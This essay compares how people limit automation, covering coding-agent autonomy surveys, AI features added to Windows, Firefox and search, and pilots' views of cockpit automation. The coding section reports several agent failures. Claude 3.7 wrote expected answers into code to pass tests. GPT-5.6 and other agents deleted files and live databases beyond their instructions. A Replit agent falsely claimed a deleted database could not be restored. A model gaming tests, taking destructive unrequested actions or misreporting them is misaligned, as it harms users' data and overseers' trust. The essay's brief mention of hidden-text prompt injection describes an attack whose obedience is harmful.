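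Faults in the agents explain many of these refusals. Twenty-three respondents said an agent's code needed checking or repair, while five were happy to accept it as it was. Seventeen reported trouble with existing code, where an agent might write its own version of something a library already provided. On average, respondents changed the agent's code about half the time. Eight of the 13 observed developers also said agents might do more than asked, such as creating extra files, rewriting whole sections or installing unnecessary packages.

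Some of the other reasons would still apply to a better agent. One respondent reviews everything because they are responsible for the code they deliver. A developer observed while using an agent disliked it when the agent kept changing things "without me actually understanding what's going on".

Seeing every line an agent writes is of little use to someone who can't tell good code from bad. All nine developers who read every change were working within their own expertise. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent choose how to write the code and didn't necessarily read it, though they watched the agent work and tested the results.

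Coding agents have improved a great deal since the autumn of 2025, but developers still give them more freedom in some kinds of work than in others. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half gave agents high autonomy in testing (53%) and documentation (51%), but fewer did in security work (39%) or planning (34%).

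Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while the kind of activity explained 2.1%. If people limited agents mainly because agents are bad at certain jobs, the kind of job should matter more, so personal habit or preference probably plays a large part. However, developers work on different projects with different risks, and the remaining 70% of the variation includes each person's own reasons for trusting an agent with one job and not another.

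### Conditions for more autonomy

Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 written answers into four overlapping groups. Reliability came up in 66% of the answers, observability (agents show what they are doing and why) in 35%, limits on what agents can reach or do in 34%, and reversibility (people can undo or contain agents' mistakes) in 19%. At least one of the last three came up in 59%.

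The developers must therefore have asked for reliability together with some limit or safeguard in at least a quarter of the answers, and for reliability alone in at most 41%. So fewer errors alone would probably not persuade most of these developers.

Programmers who limit coding agents may not value limits for their own sake. The respondent who wrote "bounded, observable and reversible" wants limits because agents fail, and would happily let an agent do far more if it could not easily cause a serious mistake that nobody noticed. Other answers are closer to a wish for control. One developer wanted to decide exactly what the agent could access, change, delete or deploy, without having to watch every action.

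In answer to a second question, developers named the one thing they would fix or add. Of the 90 people who answered both questions, 32% mentioned limits on the agent when asked about autonomy, but only 12% named them as the one improvement they wanted. The share who mentioned reliability hardly changed, from 64% to 61%. Part of the drop in mentions of limits comes from asking for a single improvement, but it still suggests that most people want an agent that does the work properly, and think about limits when someone proposes giving it more freedom.

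### Approving without looking

In the same survey, 63% of developers said they required approval or a warning before risky actions. But 64% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, such as letting the agent use the internet or read sensitive files. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% did so, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

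Reviewing an agent's code can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete a database or send a password to a stranger without leaving any trace in the finished program. Still, the developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line looked more closely at some risky actions, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

Half of all respondents agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Agreement was stronger among people who found it mentally demanding to monitor agents while doing other work, or to handle approval requests and other interruptions.

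A likely reason is that interruptions use up the attention that checking requires. The developer has to stop what they are doing, recall what the agent was working on and work out what its code does, often across several files. Rewriting the code would take even longer, whereas approving it takes a second, and it may well be fine. If so, asking for approval more often can leave developers understanding less of what they approve.

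The survey gives only modest support for that explanation. The two correlations were 0.24 and 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The other eight kinds of supervision that Wu and colleagues measured showed no clear link. Causation could also run the other way, since an agent is harder to monitor once it has built on code that nobody understood. People who approved such code also felt more pressure to keep up with others, and that pressure could cause both the strain and the hasty approvals.

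An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence that people stop paying attention. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user would. But that was true throughout the session, so it doesn't explain why they became less careful.

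Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, letting through about one in nine. Anthropic published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in making manual approval look bad, but the gap between the two is very large. For someone who has stopped reading the requests, review by a second model is probably safer than their own approval.

### What experienced users do

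Many programmers stop approving every step as they gain experience with coding agents, which suggests that they don't value approval for its own sake. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it act with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. More interruptions don't necessarily mean more supervision overall, because users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. But the interruptions do show that people who switch off approval often keep watching.

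Only 7% of users who interrupted the agent did so to take the next step themselves. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing information or correcting the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The rise in automatic approval overstates how far experience changes people's minds. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some new users may have wanted automatic approval from the start and only later found the setting. People who disliked the agent were also less likely to reach 750 sessions. Even at 750 sessions, users manually approved some actions in more than half of sessions.

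Many users nevertheless remove the limits. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly.

These figures are consistent with what developers say they want. Claude Code users reject far more plans than single actions. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task and 51% when it changed more than they had asked, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky command. Programmers seem to care more about deciding what the agent should do than about approving each command, even though a single command can do the most damage.

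### Newer models that did more than users asked

In 2025, some programmers went back to an older AI model because the newer one did more than they wanted. Cursor is a code editor that lets users choose between AI models. In a thread on its forum, *Claude 3.7 vs. 3.5 in Cursor*, one user complained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet started changing code before they had finished describing the problem. They returned to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they found "significantly more manageable". Another user went back because 3.7 could spend five minutes adding code they never wanted.

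These users were not asking for a less capable model. The person who started the thread *Claude 3.5 Feels Right* wanted some of 3.7's abilities added to 3.5. Another user there who had gone back to 3.5 called 3.7 "very smart" but said it made unwanted changes whenever their instructions became slightly less strict. A user in the first thread said 3.7 wrote better code in general, but was annoyed that it kept trying to start a program that was already running.

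A handful of forum posts can't show how many people switched. The model also may not have been the only cause of the unrequested changes. A user in *Sonnet 3.5 > Sonnet 3.7* couldn't tell whether Claude or Cursor was responsible for them. Cursor adds its own instructions to what the user writes, so the same model can behave differently in another editor. Some users said that adding their own rules had helped restrain 3.7, while others said the model ignored those rules.

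Anthropic later confirmed part of the complaint. In the system card for the Claude 4 models, a report on their tests and risks, Anthropic (2025) wrote that 3.7 tended to find ways to pass tests without solving the problem, for example by writing the expected answer into the code, and that simple instructions often failed to stop this. This is a different fault from making too many changes, but it supports the users who said that 3.7 didn't follow instructions to restrain it.

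Sonnet 4 drew the same complaint as Sonnet 3.7 had. In *Claude sonnet 4.0 Vs Claude sonnet 3.7*, a user asked whether anyone else had noticed that Sonnet 4 did more than they asked, compared with 3.7. One post isn't enough to tell whether each model really was more active than the last, or whether people notice unrequested changes more in a model they don't yet know.

Some users have also gone back to an older model that was more eager to act. When Augment Code (2025), which sells a coding assistant, made Sonnet 4.5 its default, it described the new model as inclined to ask for clarification and suggested rules to make the older Sonnet 4 less eager. In Augment Code's own usage data, Sonnet 4.5 fell from 66% of requests to 52% during the first week of October 2025, while Sonnet 4 rose from 23% to 37%. Many of the early Sonnet 4.5 requests probably came from people trying out the new default,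 but a preference for restraint can't explain the return to Sonnet 4, since it was the more eager model.

### Deleted files and databases

A model that makes too many changes wastes a programmer's time. In July 2026 some users lost their files. OpenAI had written in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though the rates remained low.

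According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the most common kind of misbehaviour appeared in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. At that rate, a developer who gave the model 20 tasks a day would see it about once a month, though most cases would do far less harm than a deletion.

In one case in the system card, a user told the model to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3, which are simulated computers on a company's servers. When the model couldn't find them where it looked, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, shut down the programs running on them and deleted working files. It stopped when the user objected, but unsaved work on one machine may already have been lost.

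Soon after the release, users reported similar accidents. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) describes how Matt Shumer, the founder of an AI company, lost almost all the files on his Mac. Bruno Lemos, a developer, had asked only for a small set of data to test an app on his own computer. The model created the data and ran the tests, then deleted the entire database behind his live service while cleaning up. He had made a backup an hour earlier.

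Jucan (2026) reported in *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* that OpenAI confirmed the deletions and called them honest mistakes. OpenAI's investigation found that they usually required several conditions at once, including that the user had given Codex full access. Shumer advised never giving GPT-5.6 full access on a machine that matters. Others recommended backups, keeping the agent away from live systems and trying it first in an isolated environment. Unlike the programmers who went back to Claude 3.5, people who follow this advice can keep the newer model and reduce its autonomy.

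An instruction alone is a weak limit. In *Horrible experience with the new 3.5 Flash High update*, a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, a user says the model deleted all their code after they had told it not to delete anything. In an earlier case at Replit, which offers an online coding tool, an agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes and then wrongly reported that nobody could restore it. According to eChai Ventures, a secondary source, Replit later separated test databases from live ones and added one-click recovery of lost data and a planning mode that can't change code. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey asked for much the same protections.

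Approval settings in the coding tool can also fail to prevent damage if the agent has access to another system. In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of the company PocketOS. Business Today (2026) reports that the agent had misread an instruction to clean up unused resources, and that the deletion was permanent and needed no confirmation. A programmer who wants to rule out this kind of accident has to keep the agent from getting credentials for the other system.

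AI developers have made later models less likely to take unrequested actions. On Anthropic's test of destructive actions, Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2% and Mythos Preview 0.8%, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. So more capable models don't necessarily take more unrequested actions.

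But Mythos 5, a later and more widely available relative of Mythos Preview, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, according to Anthropic's June 2026 system card. In October the company reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. PocketOS lost its database to a model that had done three times better than its predecessor on the test of destructive actions. Good test results are therefore a reason to relax some limits, but not to give an agent access to the only copy of anything.

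### Correcting a fault or staying the author

All these accidents were alignment failures in the sense that the agent acted against its user's intentions. Programmers who respond by blocking deletions or keeping the agent away from live data are reacting to a real fault. Such limits should loosen as the fault becomes rarer or its effects become easier to undo. OpenAI could test this by checking how many people who withdrew full access from GPT-5.6 later gave it to GPT-6 Astra.

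The wish to stay the author is easier to see when people work without an agent. Wu and colleagues found that 59% of developers did a task without one when that was faster or easier, 38% when correcting the agent would take more effort, and 51% when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. A better agent would remove the first two reasons, but even a flawless one would not remove the third. Pilots who fly by hand to stay in practice have a similar reason.

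In the survey, 46% of developers worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. Reading the code is partly a precaution against future faults, because someone who has to repair a program needs to know how it works, even if the agent that wrote it is usually right. Programmers also have a lasting reason to read it, because an employer or customer will hold them to account whichever model wrote it.

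Agents' faults explain most of the limits programmers put on commands, files and live systems. They are less of a reason for programmers to keep work for themselves, especially work they could hand over but choose to learn from. Even people who like agents can miss doing the work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 72% said agents had made coding more enjoyable, but about a quarter of all respondents said both that they enjoyed it more and that their work had become less satisfying. One said they had gone from writing code to mostly reviewing and editing it, which tired them in a different way over a long week. A more reliable agent would reduce the mistakes that person has to correct, but it would also leave them less code to write.

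## Browsers and operating systems with the AI switched off

Most programmers who limit a coding agent chose to use one, whereas people who use Windows or Firefox chose an operating system or a browser, and updates later added AI. Some of these users want the familiar product without it.

### Windows as an "agentic OS"

On 10 November 2025 Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows at Microsoft, wrote on X that "Windows is evolving into an agentic OS", meaning an operating system built around AI agents. He was advertising a session at a company conference. More than 400 people replied, almost all critically, according to The Stack's *We have work to do, admits Windows president after agentic fury* (2025).

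Microsoft's main example of such an agent was Copilot Actions, part of its AI assistant, Copilot. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes how it clicks, types and scrolls in the user's programs to do jobs such as organising files. The agent has its own account on the computer and works in a separate session, so the user can carry on with something else. In November 2025 Microsoft offered it only to people who tested early versions of Windows. It was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on, which did so for everyone who used the computer.

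The agent can read and change files in the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access* reported Microsoft's clarification that turning on the setting would not open these folders automatically, a possibility that had worried some people. Newer test versions ask for consent first, and the user can choose "always", "ask every time" or "never" for each agent. An administrator can disable agents altogether by turning off the same setting, under System and then AI Components.

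Microsoft also listed principles for these agents, including that users approve an agent's actions and can watch it work. An agent that follows these principles would be at the fifth of the ten steps of automation, below Claude Code's current default mode.

Many of the people who replied to Davuluri wanted Microsoft to fix slow performance, inconsistent design and defaults that annoy developers before it automated anything, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Windows boss posts lackluster response to ‘agentic OS’ backlash*. Few of them could have been complaining about something an agent had done to them. Others wanted to remove the AI features they already had, and Posch (2025), in *Automatically Remove AI Features From Windows 11*, described a free script that tries to do this.

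Davuluri announced Microsoft's response on 20 March 2026. Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026) lists seven immediate changes, and only one is about AI. The company promised fewer Copilot buttons, starting with Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad. The other changes included a movable taskbar, fewer automatic restarts and a faster File Explorer. If Microsoft understood its feedback correctly, much of the anger was about Windows in general, and AI was the clearest example of what the company had been working on instead of improving it. In Microsoft's July update, *Windows quality* (2026), Davuluri wrote that the improvements would start to reach most PCs in the autumn.

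In April 2026 Microsoft let people remove Copilot from Windows 11. But in June it began reinstalling Copilot on computers with business versions of Microsoft 365, this time through updates to programs such as Word and Excel, according to Ferra.ru's *Microsoft вернула ИИ-помощника Copilot в Windows 11, но не в Европе* (2026). A company's administrator could prevent this, but the settings were scattered across several menus. The change did not affect home users or anyone in the European Union.

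Over the summer, Microsoft paused its test of Ask Copilot, a taskbar search box with a built-in assistant that users couldn't turn off. It has since developed a new Windows Search that can also change settings and answer text messages. Copilot will be an optional addition, off by default, according to Windows Central's *Copilot is coming to Windows 11's new Search UI later this year*. The new search reached Microsoft's last stage of public testing in November, as Giret (2026) reported in *New Windows Search Experience With Inline Actions Comes to Release Preview Insiders*.

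In October, Microsoft announced that it would remove eight AI commands from File Explorer. Claessens (2026), in *Microsoft continue de faire le tri dans Windows 11*, notes that their functions remain available elsewhere. A test version of Microsoft's Edge browser also gained a switch for AI features that run on the user's own computer, but Vivek (2026), in *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge’s AI*, could not establish which features it turns off, so the switch may give users little control.

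The protest changed where AI appears in Windows much more than it changed Microsoft's plans. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented Windows as a platform for AI agents, with many tasks running on the PC itself (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI*). In November, he called Copilot the new "OS for work" (Kelly, 2026, *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'*).

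### Firefox's AI controls

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had a similar dispute in December 2025. Its new chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, told interviewers that he wanted to bring AI into the browser. He said the features would be optional, but many users were still angry. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (2026), Enzor-DeMeo writes that he deserved the backlash and that one of his first decisions was to build a switch to turn the AI off.

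Firefox 148, released on 24 February 2026, added AI controls to its desktop settings. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* lists five features that people can manage separately: page translation, descriptions of images in PDFs, suggested groups of tabs, previews of links, and a sidebar for a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. A single switch, "Block AI enhancements", blocks all five, along with any generative AI features that Mozilla adds later and the pop-ups that promote them. Mozilla promises that these choices survive updates. Firefox has had many updates since then, reaching version 160 on 10 November, according to MDN's *Firefox 160 release notes for developers* (2026).

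It is not entirely clear which of Firefox's AI features were on by default. TechSpot's *Firefox 148 rolls out promised AI kill switch* reported that all of them were off, while Mozilla describes them only as optional and easy to turn on or off.

The features also need different amounts of data. Translation needs the text of a page, which Firefox processes on the user's computer. The sidebar connects the user to an outside company's chatbot. The most ambitious feature, Smart Window, is a separate type of window with a built-in assistant. According to Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox*, the assistant can use open tabs and browsing history if the user permits it. Smart Window is still an English-language beta for people in the United States and Canada, who can switch back to an ordinary window at any time.

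Some people object to AI features even when they are optional. Alex Kontos, who runs a rival browser called Waterfox, refuses to build a language model into it because the model could send people's browsing data to other companies. He thinks even a model on the user's own machine can be a privacy risk. But in *Where Waterfox stands on AI and LLMs*, Kontos (2026) also criticises users who expect him to reject every kind of AI. He argues that the term covers decades of computer science, much of which is impossible to avoid.

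Enzor-DeMeo noticed the same confusion among Firefox users. Most found translation useful, although it relies on machine learning, and were more likely to turn off features that seemed closer to generative AI. Someone who asks for a browser "without AI" may only want one without a chatbot or machine-written summaries.

### Search without AI answers

DuckDuckGo is a small search engine that advertises its privacy. Its AI features include a chatbot and Search Assist, which writes a short answer to a query. People can turn these off in the settings or, since early 2026, use noai.duckduckgo.com instead. According to TechSpot's *Nine out of ten DuckDuckGo users don't want AI*, that address turns off Search Assist and the links to AI chat and hides AI-generated images, while yesai.duckduckgo.com leaves everything on. DuckDuckGo says that search otherwise works the same way at the no-AI address,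 though its image filter can't catch everything.

Much of the demand came from people unhappy with Google. In May 2026 Google announced that it was putting AI at the centre of its search engine. On 28 May, traffic to DuckDuckGo's no-AI page tripled, according to Manila Bulletin's *DuckDuckGo's 'No AI' search is surging* (2026). Traffic to the page then settled at about 84% above its earlier average, and visits to DuckDuckGo as a whole rose by around 30%. DuckDuckGo released extensions for Chrome and Firefox that make the no-AI page the default search engine.

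These figures show what people did, which makes them better evidence than complaints on social media. But the article appeared only five days after the peak, so it can't show whether the newcomers stayed. It also gives no visitor numbers, and a small page can triple its traffic without attracting many people. In December 2025 DuckDuckGo had 0.78% of the search market and Google had 90.82%, according to Windows Central's *Is Bing search minus AI better than Google?*. A 30% increase would have brought DuckDuckGo's share to only about 1%.

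### How many people want the AI off

In January 2026 DuckDuckGo held a public vote on AI. In the final count, as reproduced by the aggregator Feedbagel, 90% of the 175,354 votes were for "NO AI". Mozilla's figures seem to conflict with that result. In the months after the AI controls came out, about 1% of Firefox users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features.

The vote is very weak evidence of what the public thinks, or even of what DuckDuckGo's users think. Anyone on the web could take part, and DuckDuckGo did not track voters, so it couldn't separate its own users from everyone else. People who dislike AI had more reason to vote and to share the link. TweakTown's *'AI should be a choice. Here's where you stand'* adds that DuckDuckGo attracts people who care about privacy and are therefore less likely to trust AI.

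Mozilla's 1% figure is based on what users did, but it probably underestimates how many would rather have no AI. Some won't have heard of the switch. Others may never have noticed the features, or may have had nothing to turn off if TechSpot is right about the defaults. The people who objected most strongly may already have left for a browser such as Waterfox.

Representative surveys avoid the problem of self-selected voters, but their questions still have to be relevant. Enzor-DeMeo cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center report in which roughly half of American adults said they used AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024. In the same report, 59% were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Many people therefore use AI without trusting the companies that make it. But the 59% doesn't measure demand for more personal control, because someone can distrust those companies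 and want stricter laws without wanting a switch in their browser.

Enzor-DeMeo concludes that having the option to turn the AI off matters most, even to people who never use that option. The control explanation predicts this, and Mozilla's figures are consistent with it, but they are equally consistent with most users not caring either way. To tell which is right, Mozilla would need to know whether complaints fell after it added the switch, or whether people trusted Firefox more once they knew about it.

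### Which objections would remain

People object to AI in these products for several reasons, and better AI would remove only some of them.

| Objection | Example | If the AI worked perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | A wrong answer above the search results | It would disappear |
| Privacy | A browser sends a person's history to another company | It would remain |
| Clutter | A Copilot button in Notepad | It would partly remain |
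| Imposed defaults | Copilot returns to an office computer through an update | It would remain |

An agent's errors can include security failures. Microsoft warns that text hidden in a document can override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak files or install malware. This counts as an error because an agent that worked perfectly would ignore the hidden text.

The privacy objection could become stronger as AI improves, because a more capable assistant can make use of more of a person's files, messages and history. Running the model on the user's own computer reduces this concern, because the data can stay there. People who choose DuckDuckGo's no-AI page over its ordinary one are more likely trying to avoid errors or clutter than to protect their privacy, since the company receives the query either way.

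Someone who searches in order to read and compare several sources doesn't need a summary, even an accurate one. A perfect assistant might still remove some of the clutter by appearing only when it was useful.

A more accurate AI would not satisfy someone who objects because a company changed their computer without asking. Reactance may add to their anger, but people also have practical reasons to dislike unrequested changes, such as the time it takes to find the setting and undo them.

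Some people object to generative AI itself. In October 2026, many people reacted angrily when a Microsoft executive said that AI had sped up the Windows design team's work, according to TechRadar's *'This is how Linux goes mainstream'*. The designers' use of AI did not add AI features to users' computers, so neither an off switch nor a better model would satisfy these critics.

### The case for leaving AI on

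Companies have a good reason to turn useful functions on by default, because most people never change the setting. If translation were off, someone who couldn't read a foreign-language page might never learn that the browser could translate it. Similarly, ChatGPT's free users rarely used a reasoning model until GPT-5's router began choosing one for them.

But the same argument weakens any claim that people who leave AI on have accepted it. If most people never change a default, a company should expect few users to turn the AI off, whether or not they like it. Mozilla could measure preferences better by asking a random group of new users to choose between AI on and off when they first open Firefox, with neither option preselected.

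Whether a function should be on by default also depends on what it can do. An unwanted agent could change or delete someone's documents, whereas an offer to translate a page is at worst a brief distraction. Microsoft's decision to leave its agents off by default was therefore sensible, even though fewer people will discover them.

A company can also tell people about a feature without turning it on, for example by offering it once and remembering the answer. Repeated offers soon become clutter, which is why Firefox's switch for blocking AI features also stops the pop-ups that offer them.

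## Airline pilots and cockpit automation

A pilot who turns off the autopilot has to take over the flying, whereas someone who turns off Copilot in Windows does without it. Researchers were asking pilots about the choice between flying manually and using the autopilot long before ChatGPT existed.

### What each system does

Before departure, the pilots enter their route into the flight management computer, which works out a path to the destination, with a height and speed for each point. The autopilot follows that path by moving the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, adjusts the engines to hold the right speed.

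Suppose an air traffic controller tells the crew to turn left and descend earlier than planned. At the highest level of automation, a pilot types the change into the flight management computer and the autopilot follows the new path. One level down, the pilot turns knobs on a panel to set a heading, an altitude and a rate of descent. The autopilot still steers, but it no longer follows the computer's route. At the next level down, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and steers by hand, often with the autothrottle on and the flight director showing which way to go. The pilot can also switch those off and fly from the basic instruments, which pilots call flying on raw data.

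Envelope protection is software that helps keep an aircraft within the limits of speed, bank and pitch beyond which it may stall or suffer damage. On the Airbus A320, computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and block any that would exceed these limits. The pilot can't normally override this, even when flying by hand. The Boeing 747-400 warns the pilot but doesn't prevent the manoeuvre.

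### The NASA survey

In *Pilot Opinions on High Level Flight Deck Automation Issues*, Tenney, Rogers and Pew (1995) surveyed 132 pilots from five US airlines for NASA. Forty-six flew the A320, 47 the 747-400 and 39 the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, which were then each manufacturer's newest aircraft with enough experienced crews. Each pilot received $150 for answering 94 questions. The pilots had volunteered after seeing notices at work, so they may have been more interested in automation than most of their colleagues.

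The pilots liked the automation they had. On a scale from one to five, they gave an average of 4.39 for how consistently they used its components when appropriate. They would also have welcomed slightly more of every type the researchers asked about, especially automation that provides information.

The pilots ranked eleven qualities of good automation, putting dependability first, then predictability and simplicity. When ranking what makes automation trustworthy, they put comprehensibility third, ahead of simplicity. Flexibility and adaptability ranked much lower. Apart from dependability, the top qualities all make a system easier to understand or predict, so these pilots cared more about knowing what a system would do than about how flexibly it could respond.

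They then rated how promising and how concerning three levels of automation were. The table shows the overall averages and some of the separate ratings, all out of five.

| | Unassisted pilot | Shared | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Promise overall** | 2.68 | 3.79 | 3.79 |
| Keeps the pilot involved | 4.24 | 4.14 | 3.15 |
| Reduces workload | 1.88 | 3.42 | 4.08 |
| Increases safety | 2.25 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
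| **Concern overall** | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.29 |
| Loss of flying skill | 1.85 | 3.11 | 3.90 |
| Complacency | 2.30 | 3.13 | 3.95 |
| Too much or too little work | 3.83 | 3.10 | 3.32 |

Pilots rated shared and full automation equally promising, but for different reasons. They rated full automation better on workload and precision, and shared control better at keeping them involved and informed. Full automation raised more concern, so Tenney and colleagues concluded that moving from manual to shared control was the most promising step. The ratings reflect what pilots thought automation could lead to, not what it had done.

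The pilots also compared the highest level of automation available in various situations with the level they would ideally use. They wanted more help with communication, juggling tasks and preparing for a flight, but would ideally have used less automation than was available for controlling the aircraft and for most phases in the air. Programmers show a similar preference when they give agents tedious jobs and keep the design work for themselves. The pilots' aircraft already let them choose a lower level of automation, so they were not asking for any to be removed.

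Pilots also answered questions about whether each system made them feel that they were controlling the flight or managing the automation. Automatic rudder, which needs almost no attention, made them feel in control of the flight. The flight management computer, which needs a lot of typing and checking, made them feel that they were managing the automation. Giving a person more to enter or approve can therefore reduce their sense of control. Automatic landing also made pilots feel that they were managing the automation, perhaps because they were less familiar with it and had to watch it closely near the ground.

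Pilots rated their preferences for envelope protection on a scale from one, for a limit they can't exceed, to five, for a warning that leaves them free to act. MD-11 pilots averaged 3.59, 747 pilots 3.45 and A320 pilots 2.67. Age probably doesn't explain the difference, because the A320 and 747 pilots were about the same age and the MD-11 pilots were much older. The A320 pilots may have learned from experience that hard limits work well, or they may have adopted Airbus's view of them in training. Either way, pilots who used the more restrictive system were more willing to accept it, which fits the idea that some resistance to automation comes from unfamiliarity.

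### How much pilots want to fly by hand

More recent surveys seem to disagree about how much pilots want to fly by hand. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) surveyed 273 pilots at one major US airline, about 4.5% of its pilots, and 85.3% said they flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed. *Safety Culture, Training, Understanding, Aviation Passion* (Petitt, 2019) collected 7,492 responses to an international survey, mostly through social media and pilots' organisations. In that survey, 74% of pilots preferred to have the autopilot on and 75% thought automated flight was safer.

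The two results are compatible, because flying by hand as much as possible can still mean only a few minutes at each end of a flight. Of the pilots in Bhana's survey who gave a height for switching the autopilot on after take-off, 58% did so by 18,000 feet. On the way down, 79% waited until 10,000 feet or lower to switch it off. A pilot can enjoy flying those stretches by hand and still be glad of the autopilot during hours of cruise.

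Some pilots in Bhana's survey used a lower level of automation to keep their attention on the flight. One preferred to set a rate of descent instead of letting the flight management computer control the descent, and another turned off the flight director "to stay mentally sharp". Others switched off the autopilot when programming it became too much work.

Automation often reduces pilots' workload. *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020), by the airlines' trade association IATA, drew on responses from 5,650 pilots. Of those who answered a question about what they would do if they lost track of the situation, 79% said they would keep the automation on, and nearly all of them gave workload as a reason. Switching it off makes much more sense when the automation itself is causing the confusion than when a tired crew is dealing with bad weather.

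Pilots who said they understood their aircraft's systems well were more likely to fly by hand. In Petitt's statistical model, reported understanding was the strongest predictor of hand-flying, ahead of passion for aviation, training and the airline's safety culture. This fits poorly with the theory that people limit automation mainly because they don't understand it. But the data were self-reported, and flying by hand may teach pilots how the aircraft works.

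Some pilots also prefer to fly manually because they enjoy it, which a more reliable autopilot would not change. Two of the pilots IATA quoted called manual flying the part of the job they enjoyed most, and one in Bhana's survey said that becoming a monitor had caused a "huge decrease in job satisfaction".

### The worry about lost skill

Pilots usually defend hand-flying as a way to keep a skill they may suddenly need. Several surveys found widespread concern about losing that skill, but they covered different groups of people.

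The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) received 151 responses to a survey about cockpit automation. Eighty percent said that basic manual and mental flying skills decline without practice, and 149 of the 151 thought training in those skills would be useful. AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* describes the respondents as pilots but doesn't say how EASA found them, so the percentages may not represent all European pilots.

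Bhana's evidence comes from pilots at a single airline. Of the 105 who wrote about automation in their own words, a third said the decline of traditional flying skills was a significant issue. Some were talking about their colleagues, including one who complained that many co-pilots relied on automation "way too much". People may notice a decline in others more readily than in themselves.

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), an article from an aviation training publisher, describes a 2025 survey of airline heads of training, training managers and chief pilots, who are responsible for other pilots' skills. The article gives the number of airlines as both 22 and 23. Thirty percent of respondents admitted they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots could fly manually. Most wanted pilots to practise manual flying on ordinary flights as well as in simulators.

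None of these surveys measured skill, but a separate analysis of flight data described by Halldale comes closer. At one large airline outside Europe, 25% to 30% of pilots began using a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Their landings weren't necessarily bad, but Sunjoo Advani, whose company ran the 2025 survey, considered this poor manual flying. He also described a senior examiner who struggled to fly straight and level in Direct Law, a backup mode in which the A320's computers give the pilot much less help. Without earlier records from the same pilots, the data can't show that automation caused the poor technique.

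Automation may weaken pilots' mental skills more than their physical control of the aircraft. Petitt cites research in which pilots who lacked practice kept their hand control fairly well, but the mental skills they needed for manual flight declined. A pilot flying by hand has to judge speed, height and distance together and decide what to do next, and a computer normally does much of that work. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, also reports a pattern in accident and incident records of manual-flying errors linked to weak mental skills.

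### Experience or professional culture

Pilots who report the same problem may not all have learned about it from experience. In *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, Hutchins and colleagues interviewed pilots who were about to start flying the A320. Some had flown other automated aircraft and some had not, but both groups expressed the same concerns. They expected the aircraft to do everything, leave them little to do and erode their skills.

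Hutchins and colleagues suggest that pilots share a body of beliefs about automation and draw on it when they answer a survey. This would explain why the researchers found a remarkably similar pattern of answers when they repeated questions that the psychologist Earl Wiener had asked ten years earlier, even though the airline was different and the pilots had more experience of automation.

The researchers also used the interviews to predict how pilots had answered that survey. For ten statements, they predicted whether most pilots would lean the same way or split into two camps, and they were right about nine. However, they had already examined the survey data, so this was a weaker test than a prediction made in advance.

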